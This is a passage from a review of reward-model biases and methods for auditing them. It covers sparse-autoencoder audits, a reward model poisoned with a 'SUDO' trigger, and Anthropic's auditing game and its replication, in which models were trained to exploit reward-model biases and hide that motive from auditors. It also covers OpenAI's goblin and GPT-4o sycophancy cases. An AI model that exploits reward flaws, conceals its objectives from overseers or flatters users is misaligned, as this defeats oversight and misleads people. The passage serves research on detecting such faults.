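Swapping the pairs with the strongest safety features reduced safety performance the most and did not reduce chat performance. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers changed the data and observed a specific effect. But the evidence applies to the 32 features as a group, so any one of them could still respond to something else.

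Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched for biases by having a language model propose and revise them, and they say their first attempts with internal features were less fruitful. They don't present this as a measured comparison, and better autoencoders might change the result. Their remark is still relevant because they were trying to find unnamed biases, unlike most other researchers who have worked with these features.

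### Locating a bias that already has a name

Most of the remaining work begins with a known bias, as *BiasReducer* did, and looks for the features that carry it. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) began with markdown formatting. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one with markdown and one without. They ran the pairs through a reward model, measured how much each feature's activation changed, and divided the average change by a measure of how much the change varied from pair to pair. They then set the ten features with the highest ratios to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

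On average, this changed the accuracy of six reward models on RM-Bench as follows:

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (better answer more elaborate) | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Hard (better answer plainer) | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 30, so markdown features account for some of the models' preference for elaborate answers. Most of the gap remains, probably in part because RM-Bench's elaborate answers are also longer and more detailed, and length wasn't varied in the 500 pairs.

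The same features can matter to different degrees in different reward models. Sun and colleagues found features in a Skywork model and removed the same features from a model called Tulu. Tulu's Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Tulu now did better when the correct answer was the plainer one, so the edit reversed the bias. Accuracy also fell by about 10 points on the Normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style, which suggests the features also carried useful information.

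The researchers used an existing autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1's base model, not on a reward model. It reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well only in the first ten layers, and even there, replacing a hidden state with its reconstruction changed the reward by roughly 0.65 to 1.14 points. The errors grew sharply in later layers, probably because reward training had changed those layers more. These errors mattered little for markdown, since most of the relevant features were in layers 1 to 3. But a bias learned during reward training may be represented in the later layers, where the base model's autoencoder is least reliable.

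### Detecting a manipulated comparison

The ETH Zürich researchers trained autoencoders on the reward models themselves. For *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, they altered pairs of responses until the reward model switched its preference from the better response to the worse one. They used three kinds of alteration:

- GPT-4o reworded both responses, starting with the tokens that had the largest gradients.
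- They added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one, such as a sentence calling it helpful and safe.
- They added the word "SUDO" to the prompt of a reward model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned to reverse its preferences whenever that word appeared.

A small neural network then learned to tell altered pairs from ordinary ones. One version used the reward model's hidden states and the other used the autoencoder's features, averaged in both cases over the tokens of each response. These are the accuracies on dialogue data about harmlessness, where 50% is chance:

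| Alteration (reward model) | Hidden states | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording (Skywork 8B) | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Added phrases (Skywork 8B) | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Trigger word (poisoned model) | 54.3% | 92.7% |

The autoencoder computes its features from the same hidden states, so it can't add information. Averaging over tokens may explain the difference. A feature that is active on only a few tokens is zero on the rest, so it remains visible in the average, while the corresponding pattern in the hidden states gets mixed with everything else in the response.

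Setting the relevant features to zero or reversing them restored the correct preference in 95.1% of the pairs altered with the trigger word. For the Skywork model, it restored the correct preference in only 29.5% of the reworded pairs, and the model's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 87.0% to 81.4%. The trigger word's effect seems to depend on a few features, while the effect of rewording is spread across more of them.

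Some of the reworded pairs may not show reward model errors. In one example, the rewording changes a careful reply to someone who drinks to feel better into "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". A person might also prefer the other response after this change, in which case the reward model was right to change its preference.

The researchers also produced heat maps by scoring how much each token contributed to the suspicious features. In their examples from the poisoned model, the added phrases and the trigger word stood out, but the scores for reworded responses were spread across many tokens. This agrees with the imaginary reward model above, where the compliment was easy to see and length was not. This was an easier test than the one Adebayo and colleagues gave their participants, because the researchers had already found the suspicious features by comparing altered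 and ordinary text.

The researchers located all of these features after choosing the alteration. An auditor who didn't know the trigger word would have no triggered examples to train the detector on, and a heat map can highlight the word only in a prompt that contains it.

### Labels are guesses

An autoencoder can find candidate features that nobody has listed, but it identifies them only by number. Researchers usually have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it, as Verhoeven and colleagues did.

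These descriptions can be misleading even for simple features. Markdown feature 10175 in SteerRM activates on the pairs of asterisks that mark bold text, but GPT-4o-mini had described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". This reasonably summarises what people tend to put in bold, but someone scanning the labels for formatting biases would pass over it. Sun and colleagues recognised it as a formatting feature because they had already selected it using pairs of responses that differed only in markdown.

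Two of the features that raise SARM's reward have similar problems. GPT-4o labelled feature 60427 as ethical considerations, but one of its three published examples is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature could realistically be rewarding a stock closing line, given the effect Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found for "Hope this helps!" Feature 58353 is labelled "Calculations and programming", but two of its three examples contain a final answer in a box, a common format in mathematical solutions. Most answers to a mathematics problem, right or wrong, contain calculations. If the feature responds to the box, it may reward a wrong answer for its layout.

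The top-ranked feature in *SAFER* has a label that seems to contradict its score. GPT-4o described the feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but by the formula, its score of +0.59 means that it is more active in the safer responses. Shi and colleagues also describe a case in which it led the reward model to favour the better response. The feature may respond to any discussion of harmful topics, including refusals that name them.

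GPT-4o's safety ratings exactly matched human ratings for over 80% of 500 randomly chosen features. This agreement is some evidence that GPT-4o read the examples correctly, but the human raters saw the same examples and could have made the same mistakes. Neither the raters nor GPT-4o tested what happens when the property a feature supposedly represents is changed.

A rewriting test can settle such questions. For feature 60427, the autoencoder points to the closing line as worth testing. A researcher could add that line to answers with no ethical content, which is easy to do without changing anything else, and add ethical advice to other answers without the line. If only the closing line activates the feature and raises the reward, the label is wrong and the feature is a likely bias.

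How much this helps depends on which features the researcher examines. A feature with a large weight may hardly vary between responses to the same prompt, so it makes sense to rank features by how much they contribute to actual differences in reward between responses. That ranking would miss a preference for one language model's style if the preference were spread over many features that each contribute very little.

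It would also miss features that never become active in the audit data. Zhang and colleagues used responses from RM-Bench to label SARM's features, and they note that some features are active too rarely to get a description. If SARM had a feature for triple spaces between words, it would probably be among them. Anyone could read the feature's weight, but without an example that activates the feature, nobody would know what was being rewarded.

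## Detecting a spurious feature in the model trained on it

A feature that almost never occurs in the audit data is hard to find by examining the reward model, because there are too few examples to study. If the feature raises the reward, training a policy on that reward can supply more examples by making the feature more common, sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred.

### How a rare feature becomes common

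Suppose 0.1% of a policy's responses end with a particular stock phrase, the reward model gives these responses a bonus of 0.5 points, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. The formula for the optimal policy implies that the bonus multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The odds rise from 1:999 to about 148:999, so the phrase appears in about 13% of responses.

Someone who read 200 responses sampled before training would have only an 18% chance of seeing the phrase. In 200 responses sampled after training, they would see it about 26 times. Even a researcher who already suspected the phrase would need about 31,000 responses from before training for an 80% chance of detecting its correlation with the reward, which is 0.016 if rewards have a standard deviation of 1 point.

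The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% |

The calculation assumes that the bonus is independent of the rest of the reward, so responses with and without the phrase would otherwise score alike. If those with the phrase would otherwise score 0.3 points lower, their net advantage is 0.2 points and the phrase appears in only 0.7% of responses. If they would otherwise score 0.2 points higher, it appears in 52%. The two groups need the same distribution of scores, not just the same average, because a small β gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses. If the phrase appears only in middling answers, the best answers without it can outweigh them.

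Real training may also stop well short of the optimal policy. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy writes, and the first 2,400 responses would contain the phrase two or three times on average. Best-of-N has a firmer limit, since best-of-16 can return the phrase in at most 1.6% of cases and best-of-64 in at most 6.2%, however large the bonus. A feature's absence after a short run or a small best-of-N test is therefore weak evidence that the reward model ignores it.

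When a habit becomes common, the reward model may not be the cause, but a developer who notices the habit can check with a rewriting test. Developers would notice an odd closing phrase in 13% of responses but might miss a compliment that appeared as often, and some biases have been discovered only after a model's release.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the trained policy revealed a problem that a check on the targeted feature would have missed. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt (four here) and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. To discourage long answers, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds,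 for 600 steps each.

The researchers then tested the policies' knowledge with MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which has open-ended trivia questions. On TriviaQA, each policy also gave a probability that its answer was right. To measure sycophancy, they counted how often a policy abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
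|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, with no loss on MMLU and no significant change in sycophancy. But at the highest penalty, the policies got many more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in their answers. Their confidence also predicted correctness less well, with its AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. A developer who checked only response length, MMLU and sycophancy would have called the penalty a success.

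Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Their results show a fall in accuracy more clearly than they support this explanation for it. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points with no penalty to 43 with the highest penalty, but 15 of the extra 19 points come from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Results also seem to have varied a lot between runs, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty is 29% to 52%.

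The proposed mechanism is plausible. Hedging uses tokens, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models already penalise it, so under a length penalty hedging would lower a policy's reward in two ways. However, the researchers didn't measure whether the reward model favoured stated confidence in these runs, or whether the policies refused more questions. Accuracy and confidence didn't change in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty must have contributed to the changes seen with it. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

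Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched the same reward model, and none of the ten features that passed their final test concerned stated confidence. A developer who had tracked only those ten features during training would not have seen the policies become overconfident.

### Why audit scores can't distinguish a fix from a shift

Lamparth and colleagues prove that after a developer corrects a reward model for length bias, no score calculated for the corrected model on a fixed audit set can show in general whether the correction will work. The same scores are compatible with a real improvement, a shift to another spurious feature, or an overcorrection that makes responses worse, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set.

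A version of their example shows why. Each response has a length, confidence and accuracy, all measured in standard deviations, and only accuracy affects true quality. The reward model adds the three together, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the audit set, the three properties vary independently, so the correction looks ideal.

Length may be correlated with other properties in the starting policy's own responses, in which case rewarding length also promotes those properties. Correcting the reward then makes properties that accompany long responses less common than they would have been under the original reward, and properties that accompany short responses more common. The table compares training on the corrected reward with training on the original, with β = 1.

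| The starting policy's longer responses are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
| Less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, with more confidence |
| Slightly more accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.1 | Shift to confidence |
| More accurate | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the reward model and the correction are identical in all four rows, so every audit score is too. Only the starting policy differs. (In the paper's own version, the other spurious feature falls instead of rising. Its definitions count a change in either direction as a shift.)

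The theorem shows that audit scores can fail completely, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) that used another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Across ten reward models, accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the quality of the resulting policies at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Benchmark accuracy is therefore an informative but imperfect predictor of policy quality.

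One exception is an audit set made up of the starting policy's own responses. An auditor who knows β can then estimate the result of training by weighting each response as the optimal policy would. The estimate is unreliable for rare features. With the stock phrase from the first example, a sample of 1,000 responses contains no instance 37% of the time, and the auditor would predict that the phrase never appears after training. The predicted rate would be 13% with one instance and 23% with two.

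Corrections that pass an audit sometimes fail in practice, although the known effects are small. The length correction by Huang and colleagues looks successful when judged by the pooled correlation. Lamparth and colleagues used five reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, with and without this correction. In length-controlled comparisons, the corrected choices won 48.2% to 51.2% of the time, and two models did significantly worse with the correction than without it. For AllenAI's model, accuracy on school mathematics also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

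### The measurements that would suffice

A matching theorem gives the measurements an auditor can use to tell the outcomes apart. The auditor needs to train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare the true quality of their responses and the average level of every other spurious feature. The theorem is close to true by definition, because the paper defines the outcomes by changes in these quantities. In practice, it helps identify what published work leaves out. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias, and none reported all of these measurements.

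Someone still has to list the spurious features to measure. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and states that a clean result means only "no substitution within the measured panel". An incomplete list can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. If the researchers had measured TriviaQA accuracy but not confidence, the length-penalty experiment would have looked like a simple overcorrection.

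Correlations with length can suggest what to add to the list. One dataset has 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in the GRPO experiment. Other side effects are harder to anticipate. Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), in which policies trained with a length penalty refused too often. Miao and colleagues noticed the refusals in the policies' responses, and refusals aren't among the three features that the paper recommends as a minimum.

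Averages can also hide changes. If training makes responses more flattering on personal questions and less flattering on technical ones, the average might stay the same.

### A blind audit of a trained model

Auditors wouldn't need a complete list of features if they could investigate a model and work out what it had learned. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tested whether they could, using a model whose faults the researchers knew. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that described all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

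The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a tendency to do whatever it believed reward models favour. At first it readily admitted this, so the researchers trained it to hide the reason for its behaviour.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three of them received a sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

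The teams used several approaches:

- Ordinary conversation turned up many odd habits, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but the model's explanations were innocent.
- When they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
- When they wrote the start of a supposedly private note and let the model continue, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.
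- Sparse autoencoder features linked descriptions of the odd habits to training documents about reward-model biases.

The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found those documents, which gave them the full list. One researcher on the best-performing team found them in 90 minutes by prompting the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features that became active. The organisers later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning worked equally well. That team's success is therefore poor evidence that examining internal features can reveal something a simpler method can't.

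The autoencoder did better in another test. The text search, starting from an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, found only other recipes. The autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

Natural biases don't come with documents that explain them, so the team without data was in the most realistic position. But its task was harder than finding a spurious feature, because it had to identify a hidden cause and dozens of its effects. A developer looking for spurious features would have learned something useful just from noticing the chocolate. Anthropic points out that four teams are too few to show much about which tools work best.

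### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation on pairs of responses in which one exploited more of the biases than the other. The resulting model also exploited five biases that they had left out of this stage. They then trained it to resist an automated interrogator.

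This model was better at hiding its objective. In the original study, having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the new model. *Split Personality Training (2026)*, which tested another auditing method on the replication, reports that the model admitted to reward hacking 0% of the time in a simple baseline test.

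Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that looked more promising when they examined the 20 features with the highest total activation in an existing autoencoder trained on ordinary Llama 3.3. It became active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. These habits have nothing obvious in common except that the model had learned that reward models favour them.

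An auditor might still have overlooked this feature. In the original Llama model it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an automatic label would probably not have linked it to rewards. The researchers found it using prompts from the data used to train the model to exploit the biases, and they already knew which behaviors to look for. They didn't run a blind audit, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team doing one.

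### When internal tools help and when they mislead

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested auditing tools on many more models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to take shortcuts on multiple-choice medical questions: choosing low doses for Asian patients, diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, or choosing aggressive treatment for young patients. Each shortcut relies on a feature that shouldn't decide the answer, though none is a reward-model bias. They audited 163 versions of the model that had learned one of the shortcuts.

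A language model acted as the auditor. It knew that the medical model might be biased, saw ten of its answers, and could question it for up to 15 turns. Another language model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5. In some audits, the auditor also had one of three internal tools:

- honesty steering, which pushes the model's internal state in a direction associated with honest statements
- the Jacobian lens, which translates internal states into words they make the model more likely to produce
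- sparse autoencoder features with automatic descriptions

The auditor found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three tools helped with race, but steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21 points. In one case, the steered model mentioned lithium, a drug that wasn't in the question. The auditor decided the model was biased towards lithium, and it never tested the patient's age. The auditor's score fell from 3.11 to 1.00. In a case involving race, the Jacobian lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "minimal" and "smaller", and the score rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

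Much of the difference between the biases seems to come from what the models wrote in their reasoning. When they chose the biased answer, they cited the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age only 9%. Across the models, this rate correlated at 0.79 with the auditor's success without internal tools. The audits worked best when the model largely stated its bias, and the tools helped the auditor least on the biases it had most trouble finding. Without internal tools, the auditor also stopped early, after an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent one might have done better on age.

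Wang and colleagues also argue that how researchers plant a bias affects how easily an audit finds it. They compared audit scores with five measures of how closely each model still resembled the original. Only one of the 60 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so this evidence is thin. Anthropic's model and its replication were similar and built from the same documents, but they responded differently to the same questions. This also supports the claim, although the two studies used different base models.

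### Applying the results to natural biases

Planted biases let researchers count what an audit misses, which they can't do for natural biases that nobody has found. They also show that an internal tool can lead an auditor away from the right answer, and that a model can display dozens of odd habits without an auditor identifying their common cause. The success rates are less likely to carry over to natural biases. *Would this change your answer? (2026)*, which evaluates interpretability tools in a similar way, notes that it is unclear whether benefits measured on planted behaviours extend to natural ones.

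Planted biases are harder to find than natural ones in some ways. Anthropic and Sheshadri and colleagues both trained their models to conceal the cause of their behaviour, while a policy that picks up a stock phrase from an ordinary reward model has had no such training. When the bias is natural, an auditor can also run a rewriting test on the reward model. This wasn't possible with the 52 invented biases, because no real reward model was known to have them.

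Other differences also make the planted biases easier to detect than natural ones. The model learned about the invented biases from documents that described them in plain language, and this knowledge gave otherwise unrelated habits a shared internal feature. A policy that learns a spurious feature from rewards alone may never represent it as a reward-model bias. In the medical study, the researchers also kept only models that showed the bias often enough, whereas a natural feature might affect only a small share of responses. The age bias is probably the closest to a natural one, because the models seldom mentioned it.

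None of these trials measured how often optimisation leads someone to discover an unknown feature. To measure this, researchers could add a small bonus for a rare phrase to an ordinary reward model, train a policy on it, and show auditors responses from before and after training without telling them about the phrase. Varying the bonus and the phrase would show how common and how odd a feature has to be before people notice it.

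## Two faulty rewards discovered after release

OpenAI has published two accounts of faulty rewards that it discovered only after releasing models trained with them. Neither account is a controlled experiment, but nobody planted the faults, so the accounts show how people notice a naturally occurring fault and look for its cause.

### A rise in goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

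OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates for these increases. If one response in 10,000 had contained "goblin", a rise of 175% would bring the rate to 2.75 in 10,000. OpenAI didn't find the increases alarming, and it seems to have taken no further action until GPT-5.4, a few months later.

In March 2026 a Hacker News user, pants2, reported in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that "goblin" or "gremlin" appeared in over half of their conversations, in phrases such as "legal goblins". OpenAI acknowledges that the habit of using these words may be older than GPT-5.1. The blog Ace Linguist (2026) reports that GPT-4o used "gremlin" in November 2024, but one person's chats can't show whether the model was using the word unusually often.

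### Tracing the word to a reward

OpenAI's second investigation split ChatGPT's traffic by the personality users had selected. One option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

This linked the creature words to the Nerdy personality but didn't yet show that a reward was responsible. The instruction itself asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games, so either could explain the link. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring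 the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not of responses, and OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the bonus. Producing that figure takes at least 21 datasets, 16 of them positive. If each of the 21 were equally likely to be positive or not, 16 or more would be positive only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The bonus may still have been small, but strong optimisation can make a rare word common even then.

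Comparing responses to the same task controls for the prompt, but the responses with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the response again would help to separate the word's effect from that of the style. OpenAI reports no such test, and doesn't explain whether the reward came from a model trained on comparisons or from a language model following written criteria.

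### Why the habit outlived its cause

The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instruction, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 5% of responses with the instruction, they would rise from 0.02% to about 0.1% without it.

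The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A bonus given under one instruction should change nothing under another. But a single network generates all the responses, and weight changes that make a word more likely in one condition can make it more likely in others. Someone who noticed goblins in ordinary responses and examined only the rewards for ordinary prompts might therefore have found nothing wrong with them.

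OpenAI describes a second route. Developers reuse responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them, so a verbal tic can pass from one model to the next. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

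OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but the model still used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

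The account doesn't include a test of the repair. Mentions by one version of GPT-5.4 fell after mid-March, but users could no longer select the instruction that called for playful language, and that alone could explain the drop. Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would be a direct test.

### What people outside OpenAI could find

The Codex instruction became public when OpenAI posted it on GitHub. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. Until then, outsiders could measure GPT models' habit of using creature words but could only guess at its cause. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena comparisons, plotted these words in its own traffic and confirmed the habit.

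Direct questions were less successful. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes asking several GPT models for a creature beginning with G. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. When asked ten times what it would discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The author took this as evidence that the goblins didn't come from training on human feedback, but OpenAI's account soon contradicted him.

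His questions invited the model to talk about creatures, but its habit was to use them as metaphors while explaining something else. Ten attempts are also very few, since they would miss the word 60% of the time if it appeared in 5% of responses to a prompt. The blogger Scott Alexander came closer when he suggested that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their approval. He couldn't check this without access to the rewards. OpenAI blames the Nerdy reward and doesn't mention raters, but Alexander was right to suspect the feedback.

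### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users quickly complained about its flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

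In a hypothetical example, someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and two rewards score a candid answer and a flattering one.

| | Primary reward | Thumbs-up reward | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Switching from the first pair of weights to the second makes the flattering answer win instead of the candid one. The two rewards are the same in both cases, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would miss the reversal. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but it reports that each change had looked beneficial individually. It calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed the changes one by one.

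### Good test results and a bad feeling

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively.

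The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model that learns to flatter them will do well on both.

The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees provide a partial check on the company's account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate the user. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

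OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts may be compatible if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the employees are right, though, people had identified the problem before the release, and the company gave their judgement too little weight.

The accounts also differ on the version OpenAI restored. The company described it as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the recent updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called too sycophantic. It dated from late March and had been in use for about a month without a rollback. Users may have reacted more to the sudden change in April than to the amount of flattery. If so, a gradual increase could have gone much further before anyone complained.

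### A learned error or the wrong target

A reward can favour flattery for two reasons. It may have learned flattery as a spurious feature, much as reward models learn length. In that case, people who compared a flattering answer with an otherwise identical plain one would often disagree with the reward model. Or the reward may measure the wrong thing. A thumbs-up records whether the user liked a response. If users like flattery, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward it, and checking the model against more ratings will reveal no error.

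The problem in the GPT-4o case seems to be mainly with what the reward measured. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views. It also describes an analysis by Shapira and colleagues in which training initially makes agreement more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the others. This holds whatever the reason for the higher reward, so we can't tell from a rise in sycophancy which of the two faults a reward has.

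The goblins look more like a learned spurious feature, because OpenAI wanted playfulness and ended up rewarding words that accompany it. However, the company concedes that a single goblin could be "harmless, even charming". Part of the trouble was that so many responses made the same joke, and a reward that scores each response separately can't account for that repetition. A person comparing two answers might prefer the one with the goblin, so people judging a rewriting test could find nothing wrong with the reward. The problem would then show up only in a count across many responses.

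### Compared with length

Like length, the word "goblin" is easy to count. OpenAI could run the same word search on live traffic, responses from training and fine-tuning data, which led it to a particular reward. But the word is rare, and nobody had a reason to suspect it in advance. About four months passed between the first count and the retirement of the Nerdy personality.

Researchers had suspected sycophancy for years, unlike the goblins, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. But sycophancy is harder to measure because it requires judging tone and often facts. To repeat the goblin investigation for flattery, OpenAI would have needed a reliable classifier at every step. An LLM judge might not be reliable enough, since the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured agreeable answers far more than people did. This may be one reason why OpenAI could connect the goblins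 to one reward but attributed the flattery to several changes that "may have" contributed. Another may be that OpenAI published its second statement on GPT-4o only a week after the release.

A sycophancy test might not have been enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticises the company for not running the right tests, but also asks, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, what those tests would have shown. The results would have depended on whether the tests measured a flattering tone or the acceptance of false claims.

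### Cases that nobody reports

Both explanations come from OpenAI, which trained the models. It hasn't released the rewards or the data behind its comparisons, so nobody outside the company can repeat those comparisons. It also published both accounts only after the public had noticed the behaviour. Accounts like these leave out faults that nobody has noticed and most faults that developers find and fix privately.

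*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that people noticed this case because the symptom was a single noun that a text search can find. It concludes that less visible cases are probably much more common. The history supports the first claim, since investigators relied on searching for the word. Reported cases can't establish the second claim, and the fact that they were easy to notice isn't evidence against it.

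Suppose 20 rewards each have one fault, 4 conspicuous and 16 subtle, and people notice 90% of the conspicuous faults and 5% of the subtle ones. On average, they would notice 3.6 conspicuous faults and 0.8 subtle ones. About four fifths of the known faults would then be conspicuous, even though four fifths of all the faults are subtle. Without the 16 subtle faults, the list of known faults would be shorter by less than one case on average.

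## Which spurious features could stay unnoticed

The requirements of the detection methods are a better guide to undiscovered features than a list of known faults, because even a careful search can miss a feature that doesn't meet those requirements. The features in this table meet far fewer of them than length, which met nearly all.

| Kind of feature | Example | Method that comes closest |
|---|---|---|
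| Rare, or active only for some prompts | Doubting correct answers about former countries | Separate tests for each topic |
| Liked by the evaluators too | A convincing argument for a wrong answer | Making the evaluator solve the problem first |
| Part of what makes an answer good | Precise figures | Comparing how strongly people and the reward model prefer it |
| No short description | Gibberish that outscores good answers | Adversarial search, which finds examples but not the feature |
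| Absent from ordinary responses | Three compliments in one answer | Repeated sampling during training |

### Rare and narrowly conditional features

Once someone has named a feature, its rarity hardly matters if a rewriter can add it to any response. The number of counterfactual pairs the test needs is

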